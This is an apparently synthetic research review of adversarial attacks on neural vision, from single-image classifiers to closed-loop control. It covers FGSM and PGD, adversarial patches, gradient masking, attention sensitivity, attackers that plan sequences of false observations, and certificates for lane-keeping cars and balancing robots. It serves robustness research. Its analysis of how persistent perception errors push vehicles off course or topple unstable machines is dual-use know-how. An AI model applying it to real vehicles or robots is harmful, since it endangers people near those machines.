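# Adversarial attacks on neural vision in continuous control, and whether attention helps

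## Adversarial images, control loops and the meanings of attention

Adversarial attacks on neural vision are deliberate changes to an image, or to the scene in front of a camera, that make a neural network misread what it receives. The standard example is a photograph of a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) shifted the photograph's values by roughly the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can hold, and GoogLeNet, a leading image classifier at the time, changed its answer to "gibbon". The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) reproduces the altered copy. The mistake had no effect on any later image.

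Unlike an image classifier, a lane-keeping car affects what its camera sees next. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016), from the chip company NVIDIA, described DAVE-2, a network that turns each picture from one forward-facing camera into a steering command, thirty times a second. If one command takes the car a little too far left, the next picture shows the lane from that position, and the network can steer back. An attacker who alters one picture in thirty may therefore achieve nothing, while altering all thirty may put the car in a ditch or barely affect the steering. It is unclear in advance how much of what researchers learned from the panda applies to the car, or whether either system becomes harder to fool with attention, a name for several ways of giving some parts of a scene more weight than others.

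### Budgets, patches and what the attacker knows

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a network give a wrong output. The alteration has to be limited, since otherwise an attacker could simply replace the whole image. Most research sets a perturbation budget, ε, which is the most that any pixel value may change. With a budget of 8/255, each colour value can move by up to eight of its 255 steps, which people rarely notice. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly under a stated attack.

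The budget is one part of a threat model, which Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, divide into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The goal may be any wrong label or one particular wrong label. They concede that limiting the attacker's capabilities with a per-pixel budget matches real threats poorly, but defend it by arguing that a network that fails under this budget will almost certainly fail under more realistic attacks too. That is plausible for classifiers, but for a car it is part of what needs testing, because a misread image does not necessarily cause a wrong turn.

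An attacker cannot repaint every pixel of a road, so *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) confines the change to one region but lets it look like anything there. Brown and colleagues optimised the pattern over many photographs, positions, sizes and rotations so that a single printed sticker would work in new scenes. The classifier VGG16 labelled their photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence, but "toaster" with 99% when the sticker lay next to the banana. A picture of a real toaster, pasted in the same way, worked much less well. Their explanation is that a classifier that can give only one label picks the most salient item in the frame, and the sticker is more salient to the network than any real object. A network that resists changes of up to 8/255 on every pixel may still be fooled by such a patch.

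A white-box attacker knows the network's weights and can compute its gradients, while a black-box attacker has access to neither. The US standards agency NIST (2025) treats white-box attacks as the worst-case test and black-box attacks as the most practical ones, with a range of grey-box cases between them. Yan and Yin (2025), in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, divide black-box attacks further. Some attackers can query the system and read its confidence scores, some see only the final answer, and some build the attack on their own model and rely on transfer, meaning that it also works on the target. In control, an attacker who computes a new perturbation for every frame needs access to the camera feed and has about 33 milliseconds each time, whereas a sticker on the road requires no camera access or frame-by-frame computation.

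### FGSM, PGD and adversarial training

Goodfellow and colleagues explained why such small changes matter by starting with a single unit that multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. A perturbation η changes the sum by w·η. If every entry of η has size ε and the same sign as its weight, the sum increases by εmn, where n is the number of inputs and m is the average size of a weight. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so with m = 0.01 and ε = 8/255 the sum increases by about 47. If the signs are random instead, the contributions mostly cancel, and with weights of equal size the sum would typically change by about 0.12. Each value changes by the same amount in both cases, so resistance to camera noise is poor evidence of resistance to an attack.

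Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues guessed that they are close enough to linear for the same reasoning to work with gradients in place of weights. Write θ for the network's parameters, y for the correct label and L(θ, x, y) for the loss, a number that grows as the answer gets worse. The gradient of L with respect to the image gives the loss's sensitivity to each pixel. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step of the full permitted size:

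$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient at each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

Here Π moves any pixel that is more than ε from its original value back to that limit. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) started PGD from 100,000 random points around a test image and found that the runs ended at very similar losses. They conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients will seldom do much better than PGD, which became the usual test.

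The same paper gives adversarial training its standard form:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximisation is the attack, in practice PGD run on each training image. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on the attacked images. If the loss were small for every permitted δ, no attack within the budget could succeed. Actual training falls well short of that. The 2017 network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, kept 46% accuracy under the strongest attacks in the paper. Mądry and colleagues also found that robust networks need considerably more capacity than ordinary ones. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper mostly about language models, still count robustness to small bounded perturbations as largely unsolved.

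### Gradient masking and adaptive attacks

PGD can fail against a network because no adversarial example exists within the budget, or because the gradient steers the search away from adversarial examples that a different search could find. The second case is called gradient masking, and it makes the network look more robust than it is.

Gradient masking is common. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences that were accepted at a leading machine-learning conference that year and were said to be robust to white-box attacks. Seven relied on masked gradients, and they broke six of those completely and one partially. Adversarial training was one of the two defences that did not rely on masking. They attribute masking to steps with no usable derivative, randomness at test time, and long chains of computation in which each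 pass feeds the next, so that gradients vanish or explode. An attention system that inspects an image in a series of glances runs its network several times in a row, and may choose each crop at random or by a non-differentiable rule. It could therefore pass a PGD test because its gradients are masked, even if its vision is no more robust.

Athalye and colleagues also list five warning signs of gradient masking: one-step attacks beat iterative ones, black-box attacks beat white-box ones, random search finds adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks miss, a larger budget does not help the attacker, and an unlimited budget does not always let the attacker win. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of networks that read ballots, contains a clear example of the last sign. One network kept 16% accuracy under an iterative attack with a budget of 255/255, which is enough to turn any picture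 into any other. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues point out in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) that the five signs miss some cases of masking, so a defence that shows none of them may still depend on it.

A defence has to survive adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of that particular defence. If a step in the defence has no derivative, the attacker can substitute a smooth approximation when computing gradients, and if a step is random, the attacker can average over many draws. *Keep It Real* (2025) reports such tests on two defences that compress and reconstruct an image to remove the perturbation. Hyperprior held up well against attacks through its own gradients but failed against black-box attacks and attacks using approximated gradients. The other defence, built to produce more realistic reconstructions, lost only a little accuracy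 under the same attacks.

Testing a defence with adaptive attacks does not guarantee that it is robust. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen published defences they examined, although the inventors had tested nearly all of them with adaptive attacks. Often the inventors had reused an attack designed for an earlier defence. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis has shown to be ineffective. Tramèr and colleagues held that the work of breaking defences could not be automated. The 2025 benchmark gives some reason to doubt this, since the best language-model agent of early 2025 broke 21% of the defences taken from real research code. A robustness figure for a model with attention is therefore good evidence only if the attacker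 knew about the attention mechanism and targeted it.

### From one label to a stream of actions

In control, the network acts as a policy π that turns the current observation into an action, $a_t = \pi(o_t)$. The action changes the world, which then produces the next observation, forming a closed loop. Actions are continuous when they are real numbers, such as a steering angle or the torque on a robot's joint. Designers often score a policy by its return, the sum of the rewards $r_t$ that it collects over an episode. An attacker of a policy looks for a sequence $\delta_1, \dots, \delta_T$, rather than the single δ used to raise a classifier's loss. Each $\delta_t$ must stay within the budget, and together they should lower the return or take the machine somewhere it should not go.

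DAVE-2 outputs 1/r, where r is the turning radius in metres. The value is negative for left turns and positive for right turns, and passes smoothly through zero when the car drives straight. An attack therefore has no label to flip, and anyone who reports its "success rate" has to choose how large an error counts as a failure. Bojarski and colleagues set their threshold at one metre from the lane centre in a simulator and counted six seconds for each simulated human intervention, so ten interventions in ten minutes give an autonomy score of 90%. With a threshold of half a metre, the same attack on the same network could look considerably more successful.

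Errors that alternate between left and right tend to cancel, while small errors in a constant direction add up. Suppose an attack biases 1/r by 0.001 on a straight road, so that the car follows a circle of one kilometre radius. At 25 metres per second, the car moves sideways by less than a millimetre in the first frame. Without correction, it is a metre off course after about 1.8 seconds, or 54 frames.

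Successive video frames are so similar that Bojarski and colleagues sampled their training video at only ten frames a second to avoid near-duplicates. This similarity helps attackers, because a change that works on one frame has a good chance of working on the next. A system with memory can check a suspicious frame against its neighbours, but attackers can also target the memory. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on object trackers that alters a few scattered frames and causes long-lasting failure. The similarity between frames also means that the 1,800 frames in a minute of driving should not be treated as 1,800 independent trials.

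The NVIDIA simulator ran in a closed loop, redrawing the next frame of a recorded drive after each command to show the road from the car's new position. An open-loop test, which only replays the recording and compares steering angles, cannot show whether the car would have recovered from an error. Bojarski and colleagues had to add shifted and rotated views to the training data, each labelled with the steering that would bring the car back within two seconds, because a network trained only on good human driving slowly drifts off the road. An attack can push a machine into situations where it sees views that its training never covered, and feedback may shrink or enlarge the resulting error, depending on the dynamics.

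The vision network is often only one part of the system that decides what a vehicle or robot does. DAVE-2 goes straight from pixels to steering, but many vehicles pass the output of perception to a planner and the plan to a controller, and combine cameras with radar or laser sensors. Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri warn in *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems* that errors can spread and grow along this chain, as do Li and colleagues. The chain can also stop an error, for instance when radar contradicts the camera or a planner discards an obstacle that appears for a single frame. An attack can therefore succeed at the component level, where it fools the vision network, without succeeding at the system level, where it changes what the vehicle or robot does. The literature leans towards components. Of the 237 papers in the review by Lopez Pellicer and colleagues, 158 concern vision models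 in general and 79 concern autonomous systems.

### Four things called attention

The word "attention" covers at least four mechanisms in this field, and they have little in common beyond the name.

Self-attention is a type of network layer that updates each region of an image with a weighted combination of information from all regions. A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into square patches and processes them mainly with such layers. The layers use every patch and compute the weights from the image itself, so an attacker who changes the image also changes the weights. Li and colleagues note that many robots now share encoders of this kind and inherit their weaknesses.

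A learned spatial mask gives each location a number, usually between 0 and 1, and multiplies the network's features there by that number. Locations with numbers near 0 contribute almost nothing, so an adversarial patch there would be harmless if the attacker could not raise the number. But in most designs the mask also depends on the attacked image, so the attacker may be able to raise it.

A model with sequential attention queries an image repeatedly, and each query depends on the results of earlier ones. Sequential attention is often combined with foveation, in which one point appears in high resolution and its surroundings in lower resolution, as in the human eye. The lower resolution may erase a fine perturbation outside the sharp area, but a conspicuous patch may draw the next query to itself. The risk of gradient masking is highest with sequential attention.

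Active vision, which means moving the camera, is the only one of the four that captures light the first image did not. Moving the camera sideways changes the glare on a sticker and the sticker's apparent shape. This helps much less against an attacker who can alter every frame of the video feed. Active vision also makes looking an action in the control loop.

Evidence that one of these kinds of attention helps doesn't show that the others do. If a vision transformer withstands PGD better than a convolutional network (the older design, built from local filters), that is no reason to expect a robot to benefit from turning its head. If a robot uses all four kinds, only an experiment that removes them one at a time can show which ones help.

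### What would count as an answer

To test whether attention makes neural vision less brittle, which is the first question, experimenters should compare two systems with the same training data, training method and approximate size, only one of which has the attention mechanism. The result favours attention if the system that has it keeps higher robust accuracy, or a higher return, under adaptive attacks that also target the attention mechanism, and if the advantage disappears when the experimenters disable the mechanism. The result counts against attention if the advantage disappears once training is equal or the attacker adapts, or if attention adds a new target that is easier to attack. The four mechanisms need to be judged separately.

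The second question is whether findings from attacks on single-image classifiers carry over to control systems that take in an image, act and take in another many times a second. They do if the attacks and defences that rank highest on still images also rank highest in the closed loop, under the same threat model and with the outcome measured in returns, lane departures or failed tasks. Evidence against this would be attacks that reliably fool the vision network but leave the machine's path unchanged, or a policy that fails under changes a comparable classifier withstands. The vulnerability could also carry over without the ranking of defences, in which case still-image scores would be a poor basis for choosing a robot's vision network.

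## What mathematics predicts about attention and feedback

Simple calculations can predict how far an altered image shifts attention weights and how far a run of misread frames moves a car. The experiments can then confirm or refute these specific predictions.

### How one region gains or loses influence

In a vision transformer, self-attention works on a list of tokens, vectors that each describe one patch of the picture. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels, cut into squares of 16 by 16, gives 196 tokens. The layer multiplies each token $x_i$ by three learned matrices, $W^Q$, $W^K$ and $W^V$, to obtain a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The score of token j for token i is the dot product of i's query and j's key, divided by the square root of their length d. A softmax turns the scores into weights, and the output for token i is the weighted sum of the values:

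$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt d}, \qquad P_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{l=1}^{N} e^{s_{il}}}, \qquad z_i = \sum_{j=1}^{N} P_{ij}\,v_j$$

The weights for each token i are positive and add up to 1, so increasing the weight on one region reduces the total weight on the others. A layer usually runs several of these computations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices.

If all 196 scores are equal, each token has a weight of 1/196, or about 0.5%. If one token's score then rises by 8 while the others stay the same, its weight becomes $e^8/(e^8+195)$, or about 94%. Average pooling, which weights every region equally, would keep it at 0.5%. An attacker who controls one patch of the picture can change its value vector in either design, but attention also lets the attacker multiply that vector's weight by more than 180.

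A rise of 8 is plausible in theory. In a head with d = 64 whose queries and keys have entries of typical size 1, unrelated keys mostly score between −1 and 1, while a key that points in exactly the same direction as the query scores 8. Testing whether an attacker can produce such a key by changing pixels requires patch attacks on trained transformers.

The same formula can also filter a region out. If the token's score falls by 8, its weight drops below 0.0002%, and the attacker's content there hardly matters. But filtering out one token helps much less than a takeover hurts, because it removes at most the 0.5% of the weight that average pooling would have given the token, while a takeover gives it 94%. A larger patch makes filtering more valuable but also makes a takeover easier. One token needs a score lead of about 5.3 to get half of the weight, whereas 49 tokens, a quarter of the picture,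 need a lead of only 1.1 each.

The number of tokens matters too. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that if the scores stay within fixed limits, every weight must shrink roughly in proportion to 1/n as the number of tokens n grows. A token with a lead of 8 has 94% of the weight among 196 tokens, 79% among 784 (the same patch size in a picture twice as wide and high) and 23% among 10,000. Takeovers should therefore be harder in high-resolution pictures, but it is also harder for the network to concentrate on one small object that matters, such as a distant traffic light.

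Training tends to concentrate softmax attention on a few tokens. *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for this and tests the consequence on a task in which any single token is enough to determine the label. A transformer with one layer and one head still relied on a few tokens, and changing one token easily reversed its answer. The effect gradually vanished as the experimenters added heads and layers, because different heads concentrated on different tokens. Simple arithmetic also suggests that extra heads help. If one of twelve equally important heads gives an attacker's token 94% of its attention and the others give it 0.5% each, the token's overall share is about 8%, which is still sixteen times its share under average pooling but no longer enough to dominate.

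### How sensitive self-attention can be

The usual measure of a function's sensitivity is its Lipschitz constant, the smallest K for which

$$\|f(x)-f(x')\| \le K\,\|x-x'\|$$

holds for every pair of inputs. If K = 2, a change of size 0.1 in the input can never change the output by more than 0.2. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that dot-product self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant if its inputs can be arbitrarily large.

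Their proof is easiest to follow when each token is a single number and the weight of token j for token i is proportional to $e^{a x_i x_j}$. At $x_i = 0$ all the weights are equal, and the output for token i changes with $x_i$ at a rate of $a$ times the variance of the tokens, plus $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of tokens. If $a = 1$ and the other tokens are split evenly between +10 and −10, the output at $x_i = 0$ is 0. Moving $x_i$ to 0.01 gives the positive tokens more weight and raises the output to about 1, which is about 100 times the change in $x_i$. If the other tokens are at ±100 instead, the rate at zero is about 10,000, and it grows without limit as the tokens spread further apart.

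Kim and colleagues note that dot-product attention has a finite Lipschitz constant on any bounded set of inputs. Camera inputs are bounded because pixel values have fixed limits, and transformers also commonly rescale their tokens, a step called layer normalisation. The theorem therefore does not imply that a vision transformer is fragile. To judge whether it is, one needs to know how large the constant is on inputs that can occur.

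*How Smooth Is Attention?* (Castin, Ablin and Peyré, 2023) shows that, for bounded inputs, attention's Lipschitz constant grows at most in proportion to the square root of the number of tokens, and that no slower-growing bound is possible at reasonable sequence lengths. Going from 196 to 784 tokens would double the bound. According to the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), such bounds also grow with the magnitude of the inputs.

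Newer bounds also depend on how the attention weights are distributed. Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, take the two largest weights for a given query, $p_1$ and $p_2$, and show that the softmax amplifies a change in its scores by at most

$$p_1\,(1 - p_1 + p_2)$$

This reaches its maximum of 0.5 when two tokens each have half the weight. It is 0.005 when 196 tokens have equal weight, and about 0.06 when one token has 94% of the weight. By this measure, attention is most sensitive when it is split equally between two regions, and much less sensitive when it is spread evenly over many regions or concentrated on one.

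Emadi (2026), in *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability*, comes to a different conclusion about evenly spread attention. Yudin and colleagues measure the attacker's effort as the Euclidean length of the change over all scores together. Emadi lets the attacker move every score by up to the same amount, and adds up the resulting changes in the weights. The exact sensitivity at the standard softmax temperature is then

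$$\theta(p) = 4\,\max_{S}\; p(S)\,\big(1-p(S)\big)$$

where p(S) is the combined weight of a set S of tokens. The attacker raises the scores in S and lowers all the rest. With 196 equal tokens, S can be any half of them, and θ is 1, the highest possible value. With one token at 94%, θ is about 0.23. The perturbation budget in most image attacks also applies to each pixel separately, which makes Emadi's measure the closer match, although a limit per pixel does not translate directly into a limit per score.

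By either measure, a head that an attacker has captured counts as fairly insensitive, because further small changes barely move its weights, but its stable output is wrong. This could also make robustness tests misleading, because the gradient that PGD follows through the scores contains the same softmax factor. PGD may therefore stall at a head whose weights are already concentrated on one token, which would be a case of gradient masking.

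### Why the bounds say little about trained networks

Bounds for single layers become very loose when combined. The simplest bound for a whole network multiplies the constants of its layers. If each of twelve layers can amplify a change at most tenfold, the product is $10^{12}$, even if no picture triggers the worst case in more than one layer. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, call such estimates overly pessimistic, and explain why this matters for guarantees. If a classifier's scores have Lipschitz constant L in Euclidean distance, and the winning score leads the next by a margin M, no change smaller than

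$$\frac{M}{L\sqrt 2}$$

can alter the label. With M = 3 and L = 1 the guaranteed radius is about 2.1, and with L = $10^{12}$ it is worthless. The network may nevertheless be hard to fool. Brau and colleagues stress that robustness and provable robustness are separate properties.

So far, the networks with the strongest guarantees of this kind do not use attention. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional models. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) built certified image classifiers with one to two billion parameters and left out attention because it "lacks straightforward Lipschitz control". Their network moves information between regions by shifting features sideways, which never magnifies a change. Kim and colleagues proposed a version of attention that scores tokens by squared distance rather than dot product. This version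 does have a finite Lipschitz constant, but the bound on that constant still grows with the number of tokens.

Even the best Euclidean certificates cover smaller changes than one might expect from their radius. For a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels with values between 0 and 1, changing every value by 8/255 moves the picture a Euclidean distance of about 12. A certified radius of 1 covers a uniform change of only about two thirds of 1/255. It also doesn't cover a conspicuous sticker, since turning a single 16 by 16 patch from black to white moves the picture a distance of about 28.

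Experiments confirm that reducing sensitivity is not enough to make a network robust. Yudin and colleagues trained a vision transformer with a penalty that pushes attention weights away from their sensitive range, and its measured sensitivity fell considerably. Its accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard battery of attacks, rose but stayed low. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred classes, accuracy went from 2.1% to 3.6% with a budget of 2/255. On Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet, the best version went from 6.9% to 12.0%.

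Concentrated attention does not guarantee low sensitivity either. Emadi followed three language models with 774 million parameters through early training. On average, the largest attention weight in a row rose from 1% to 17%, yet at least half of the sampled rows in every sampled layer kept a θ of 0.995 or more. Only a minority of rows, in which one token held close to 90% of the weight, became much less sensitive. These figures may not hold for a fully trained vision transformer, but the formula does. θ stays close to its maximum as long as the attacker can divide the weight into two nearly equal parts.

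### Attacks that plan ahead

So far the attacker has had one picture and one output. Researchers usually model a stream of pictures and actions as a Markov decision process (MDP), in which a policy π in state s takes action a, receives a reward R and reaches the next state s′ with probability p(s′|s,a). Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, added an attacker and called the result a state-adversarial MDP. The attacker replaces the observation of s with a false one, ŝ, from a permitted set B(s). The policy chooses its action from ŝ, but the next state depends on that action and the true state s. For example, a doctored frame that shows the lane 30 centimetres too far left does not move the car, but the resulting steering command does.

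The attacker in a state-adversarial MDP can choose a different alteration for every state. A sticker on the road is a single pattern that has to work from every distance and angle, so its designer has fewer options. The worst case in the MDP is therefore at least as bad as anything a sticker could achieve, provided both are limited to the same set of alterations in each state.

One way to attack is to make the present action as wrong as possible, by choosing the ŝ in B(s) that maximises the distance between π(ŝ) and π(s). Zhang and colleagues call this the maximal action difference attack. It ignores what happens afterwards. An attacker who wants to minimise the return has to solve

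$$\tilde V(s) = \min_{\hat s \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a\mid\hat s)\sum_{s'} p(s'\mid s,a)\,\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\tilde V(s')\big]$$

Here Ṽ(s) is the return that the policy can still expect from s under the strongest attack, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. Because of the term γṼ(s′), the attacker must account for where the car ends up. A false observation that does no damage now may be the best choice if it brings the car to a place where the next one does great damage. If γ = 0, this term disappears and the attacker again tries to spoil a single decision, as with an image classifier.

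Finding the best attack on a fixed policy is a sequential decision problem. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) formulates it as an ordinary MDP. The attacker's state is the true state, its action is the false observation, and its reward is the policy's reward with the sign reversed. Because the policy is fixed, it is part of the attacker's environment, so any reinforcement-learning method can train an attacker by trial and error, without the policy's weights or gradients. On simulated robots, such attackers lowered returns more than earlier attacks did. However, the attacker must observe the true state, and training it requires running the policy many times.

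The 2021 paper also shows that a policy can be fragile without any fault in its vision. An agent crosses a small grid towards a goal, avoiding traps, and looks up its moves in an exact table, so no neural network is involved. The attacker can only report a neighbouring cell in place of the true one, yet it keeps the agent from its goal and sends it into a trap repeatedly. A better image encoder, with or without attention, cannot correct this, because the agent reads the false observation perfectly and the table then gives the wrong move. Memory can help, as a controller with eight internal states that used past observations and actions reached almost the full reward against the same attacker.

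Defence is also harder in theory than attack. Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved that some state-adversarial MDPs have no policy that is best in every state under the strongest attack, and that a policy that chooses actions randomly can do better than any deterministic one. Li, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *On the Tension between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, build on a version in which the attacker can only show false observations that leave the best action unchanged. In that version, the best policy without attacks is also the best robust policy. The grid breaks this assumption because the best move can differ between neighbouring cells. Even where the assumption holds, training may not find that policy. Li, Lv and colleagues argue that strong attackers create many points where learning stalls at safe but poor behaviour. On four simulated robots, robust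 training reduced the return without attacks by between 32% and 72%.

### How errors add up in a feedback loop

A linear example shows why planning ahead pays. Let x(t) be a car's distance from the lane centre, in metres, at frame t. The vision network reports x(t) + e(t), where e(t) is the perception error, and the controller removes a fifth of the reported distance before the next frame. The car then follows

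$$x(t+1) = x(t) - 0.2\,\big(x(t)+e(t)\big) = 0.8\,x(t) - 0.2\,e(t)$$

An error of one metre in a single frame moves the car by 0.2 metres. Each later frame removes a fifth of the remaining deviation, so after ten more frames it is about two centimetres. If the error stays at one metre, the car settles where x = 0.8x − 0.2, which is one metre off centre on the opposite side from the error. If the error alternates between plus and minus one metre, the car wobbles by 0.2/1.8, or about 0.11 metres, to either side of centre.

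| Perception error, always one metre in size | Distance from the lane centre |
|---|---|
| In one frame only | 0.20 m, then fading |
| In every thirtieth frame | 0.20 m at most |
| In every frame, alternating in sign | 0.11 m |
| In every frame, with random signs | 0.33 m (typical) |
| In every frame, with constant sign | 1.00 m |

A one-metre error in every frame moves the car about nine times as far when its sign stays constant as when it alternates, and the alternating attack has less effect than attacking a single frame. An attacker who maximises each frame's error separately has no reason to keep the sign constant. Suppose this attacker achieves errors of 1.2 metres with alternating signs, while another achieves only 0.5 metres but always in the same direction. The first moves the car by 0.13 metres and the second by 0.5. A test that scores only the vision network's error would rank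 the first attacker higher, even though the second moves the car farther.

### Unstable machines and limited actuators

The car in the example stays where it is if nobody steers. A balancing robot does not. Suppose that a deviation grows by 10% per frame if left alone, and that the controller subtracts 0.3 times the reported deviation:

$$x(t+1) = 1.1\,x(t) - 0.3\,\big(x(t)+e(t)\big) = 0.8\,x(t) - 0.3\,e(t)$$

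Disturbances fade as fast as before, but a constant error of 1 now produces a deviation of 1.5. No controller that subtracts a fixed multiple of the reported deviation can reduce that deviation to 1, because part of every correction counteracts the machine's tendency to fall.

Real actuators have limits, so an unstable machine can deviate too far to recover. Suppose the controller can change x by at most 0.2 per frame. At a deviation of 2, the natural growth is also 0.2 per frame, so beyond 2 even perfect vision cannot bring the machine back. A constant error of 1 leads to a deviation of 1.5, which is still recoverable. A constant error of 1.5 pushes the deviation past 2 after twelve frames, or 0.4 seconds at thirty frames a second, and the machine then falls even if the attack stops.

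In the car, the same limit protects against a single large error. One absurd reading of 100 metres would move the car 20 metres without the limit, but moves it only 0.2 metres with it. The limit does not help against a smaller error that persists, because the car still drifts until the reported distance is zero.

### What a certificate can cover

An attack gives one return that a policy can be brought down to, and a stronger attack might find a lower one. A certificate works from the other side, and gives a level below which no permitted attack can push the result. For the linear car such a bound is easy to derive. If the perception error never exceeds E, the deviation of a car that starts in the centre never exceeds

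$$0.2\,E\,(1 + 0.8 + 0.8^2 + \dots) = E$$

and the constant error in the table shows that the bound is exact. Suppose further that the vision network is off by at most $e_0$ without an attack, that its Lipschitz constant is L, and that the attacker can change the picture by a Euclidean distance of at most ε. Then E is at most $e_0 + L\varepsilon$, and the guarantee runs all the way from pixels to position.

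The constant L cannot be arbitrarily small, because the network has to respond to real changes. If pictures taken one metre apart across the lane differ by a distance D, a network that locates both correctly needs an L of at least 1/D. Keeping the error within half a metre under a budget of 8/255 per value, a distance of about 12, requires an L of at most about 0.04, even if the network is otherwise perfect. Both conditions can hold only if D is at least 24. The possibility of a guarantee therefore depends on the road as well as the network, and a faintly marked lane makes a guarantee harder to achieve.

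The derivation assumes that the car obeys the equation exactly, that the steering never reaches its limit, and that the bound on perception holds for every view the car might encounter. The last assumption is the hardest to satisfy, because certificates for a set of test images cover only those images, and an attacked car's camera may soon capture the road from an angle not in the set.

For policies in general, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved that the return lost to the strongest attacker is at most

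$$2\left[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right] R_{\max} \cdot \max_{s}\,\max_{\hat s\in B(s)} D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\,\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)\big)$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward in absolute value. The total variation distance $D_{TV}$ is the greatest difference between the probabilities that the policy gives to any set of actions with the true and with the false observation. The theorem needs no model of the machine, but its constant is huge. With γ = 0.99, the factor in front of the distance is about 19,800 times $R_{\max}$. Returns in such a problem lie between −100 and +100 times $R_{\max}$, so the loss can never exceed 200 times $R_{\max}$ anyway. The theorem adds information only if false observations shift the action probabilities by less than about 1% in every state, including states that the policy never visits. Its practical use has been to justify a training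 penalty on changes in the action.

A narrower certificate covers one action at a time. Zhang and colleagues compute bounds on a network's output that hold for every permitted input, and can sometimes prove that no attack within the budget changes the chosen action. When actions are discrete and the first action is unchanged, the next state is unchanged too, and the same reasoning applies at each step until an action lacks a proof. In continuous control, the proof usually allows a small change in each action. The machine then drifts into states that the unattacked run never reached, and only a bound on its dynamics can limit the total drift. For the car, action changes of up to 0.01 metres per frame can add up to 0.05 metres.

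The lack of a certificate is weak evidence that a policy is fragile. In Pong, one of Zhang and colleagues' policies kept the maximum score of 21 under a PGD attack with a budget of 1/255, even though they could not certify any of its actions.

### Predictions for the experiments

The bounds give no reason to expect transformers to be either more or less robust than convolutional networks to faint perturbations spread over the whole image. If both are trained the same way and tested with adaptive attacks, any large, consistent gap in robustness must come from something the bounds don't account for.

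An attacker using a small patch should do better by raising the patch's attention scores as well as targeting the label than by targeting the label alone. The damage should shrink if the scores are capped or if the decision draws on many attention heads. If a cap makes no difference, the softmax is probably not the weak point.

In a control loop, attackers who plan to lower the total return should do more damage than attackers who maximise the error of each action within the same perturbation budget. The difference should be largest for machines that correct slowly, and should almost vanish where one bad action ends the episode. Isolated bad frames should have little effect on a stable vehicle. The average error per frame should be a poor predictor of the vehicle's path, and the signed error, averaged over the time the loop needs to correct itself, should be a better one. Unstable machines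 should fail abruptly, with a small increase in the budget turning a slight lean into a fall.

Attention can reduce perception errors, but it cannot correct a policy that perceives a false observation accurately and then responds badly to it. Memory may help in that case, so experimenters should vary memory and attention separately.

If a policy also chooses where to look, a false observation can make it look in the wrong place and miss information it needs. The effects of an attack on a single frame should therefore last longer with sequential attention or active vision than with a fixed camera, unless the new views reveal the error.

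## Still-image comparisons of transformers and convolutional networks

The bounds on self-attention give no reason to expect transformers to resist faint perturbations better than convolutional networks. In 2021, however, several groups attacked trained networks of both kinds and found the transformers considerably harder to fool. The difference shrank or vanished when other researchers made the training more comparable. Among the most robust networks of 2025 and 2026, training affects robustness far more than the choice between attention and convolution does.

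### The 2021 results that favoured transformers

In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021) downloaded twenty trained networks and attacked them on 1,000 pictures from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. The transformer ViT-S/16 and the convolutional network ResNet50-32x4d both classified 77.6% of the unaltered pictures correctly. Under AutoAttack with a budget of 0.001 (pixel values run from 0 to 1), the transformer's accuracy fell to 48.1% and the convolutional network's to 13.2%.

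That budget is about a quarter of a step on the 255-step scale of an ordinary image file, so saving the attacked picture in that format would round the perturbation away. At 0.003, the two networks kept 6.0% and 0.2%. At 0.01, about two and a half steps, none of the twenty kept more than 0.1%.

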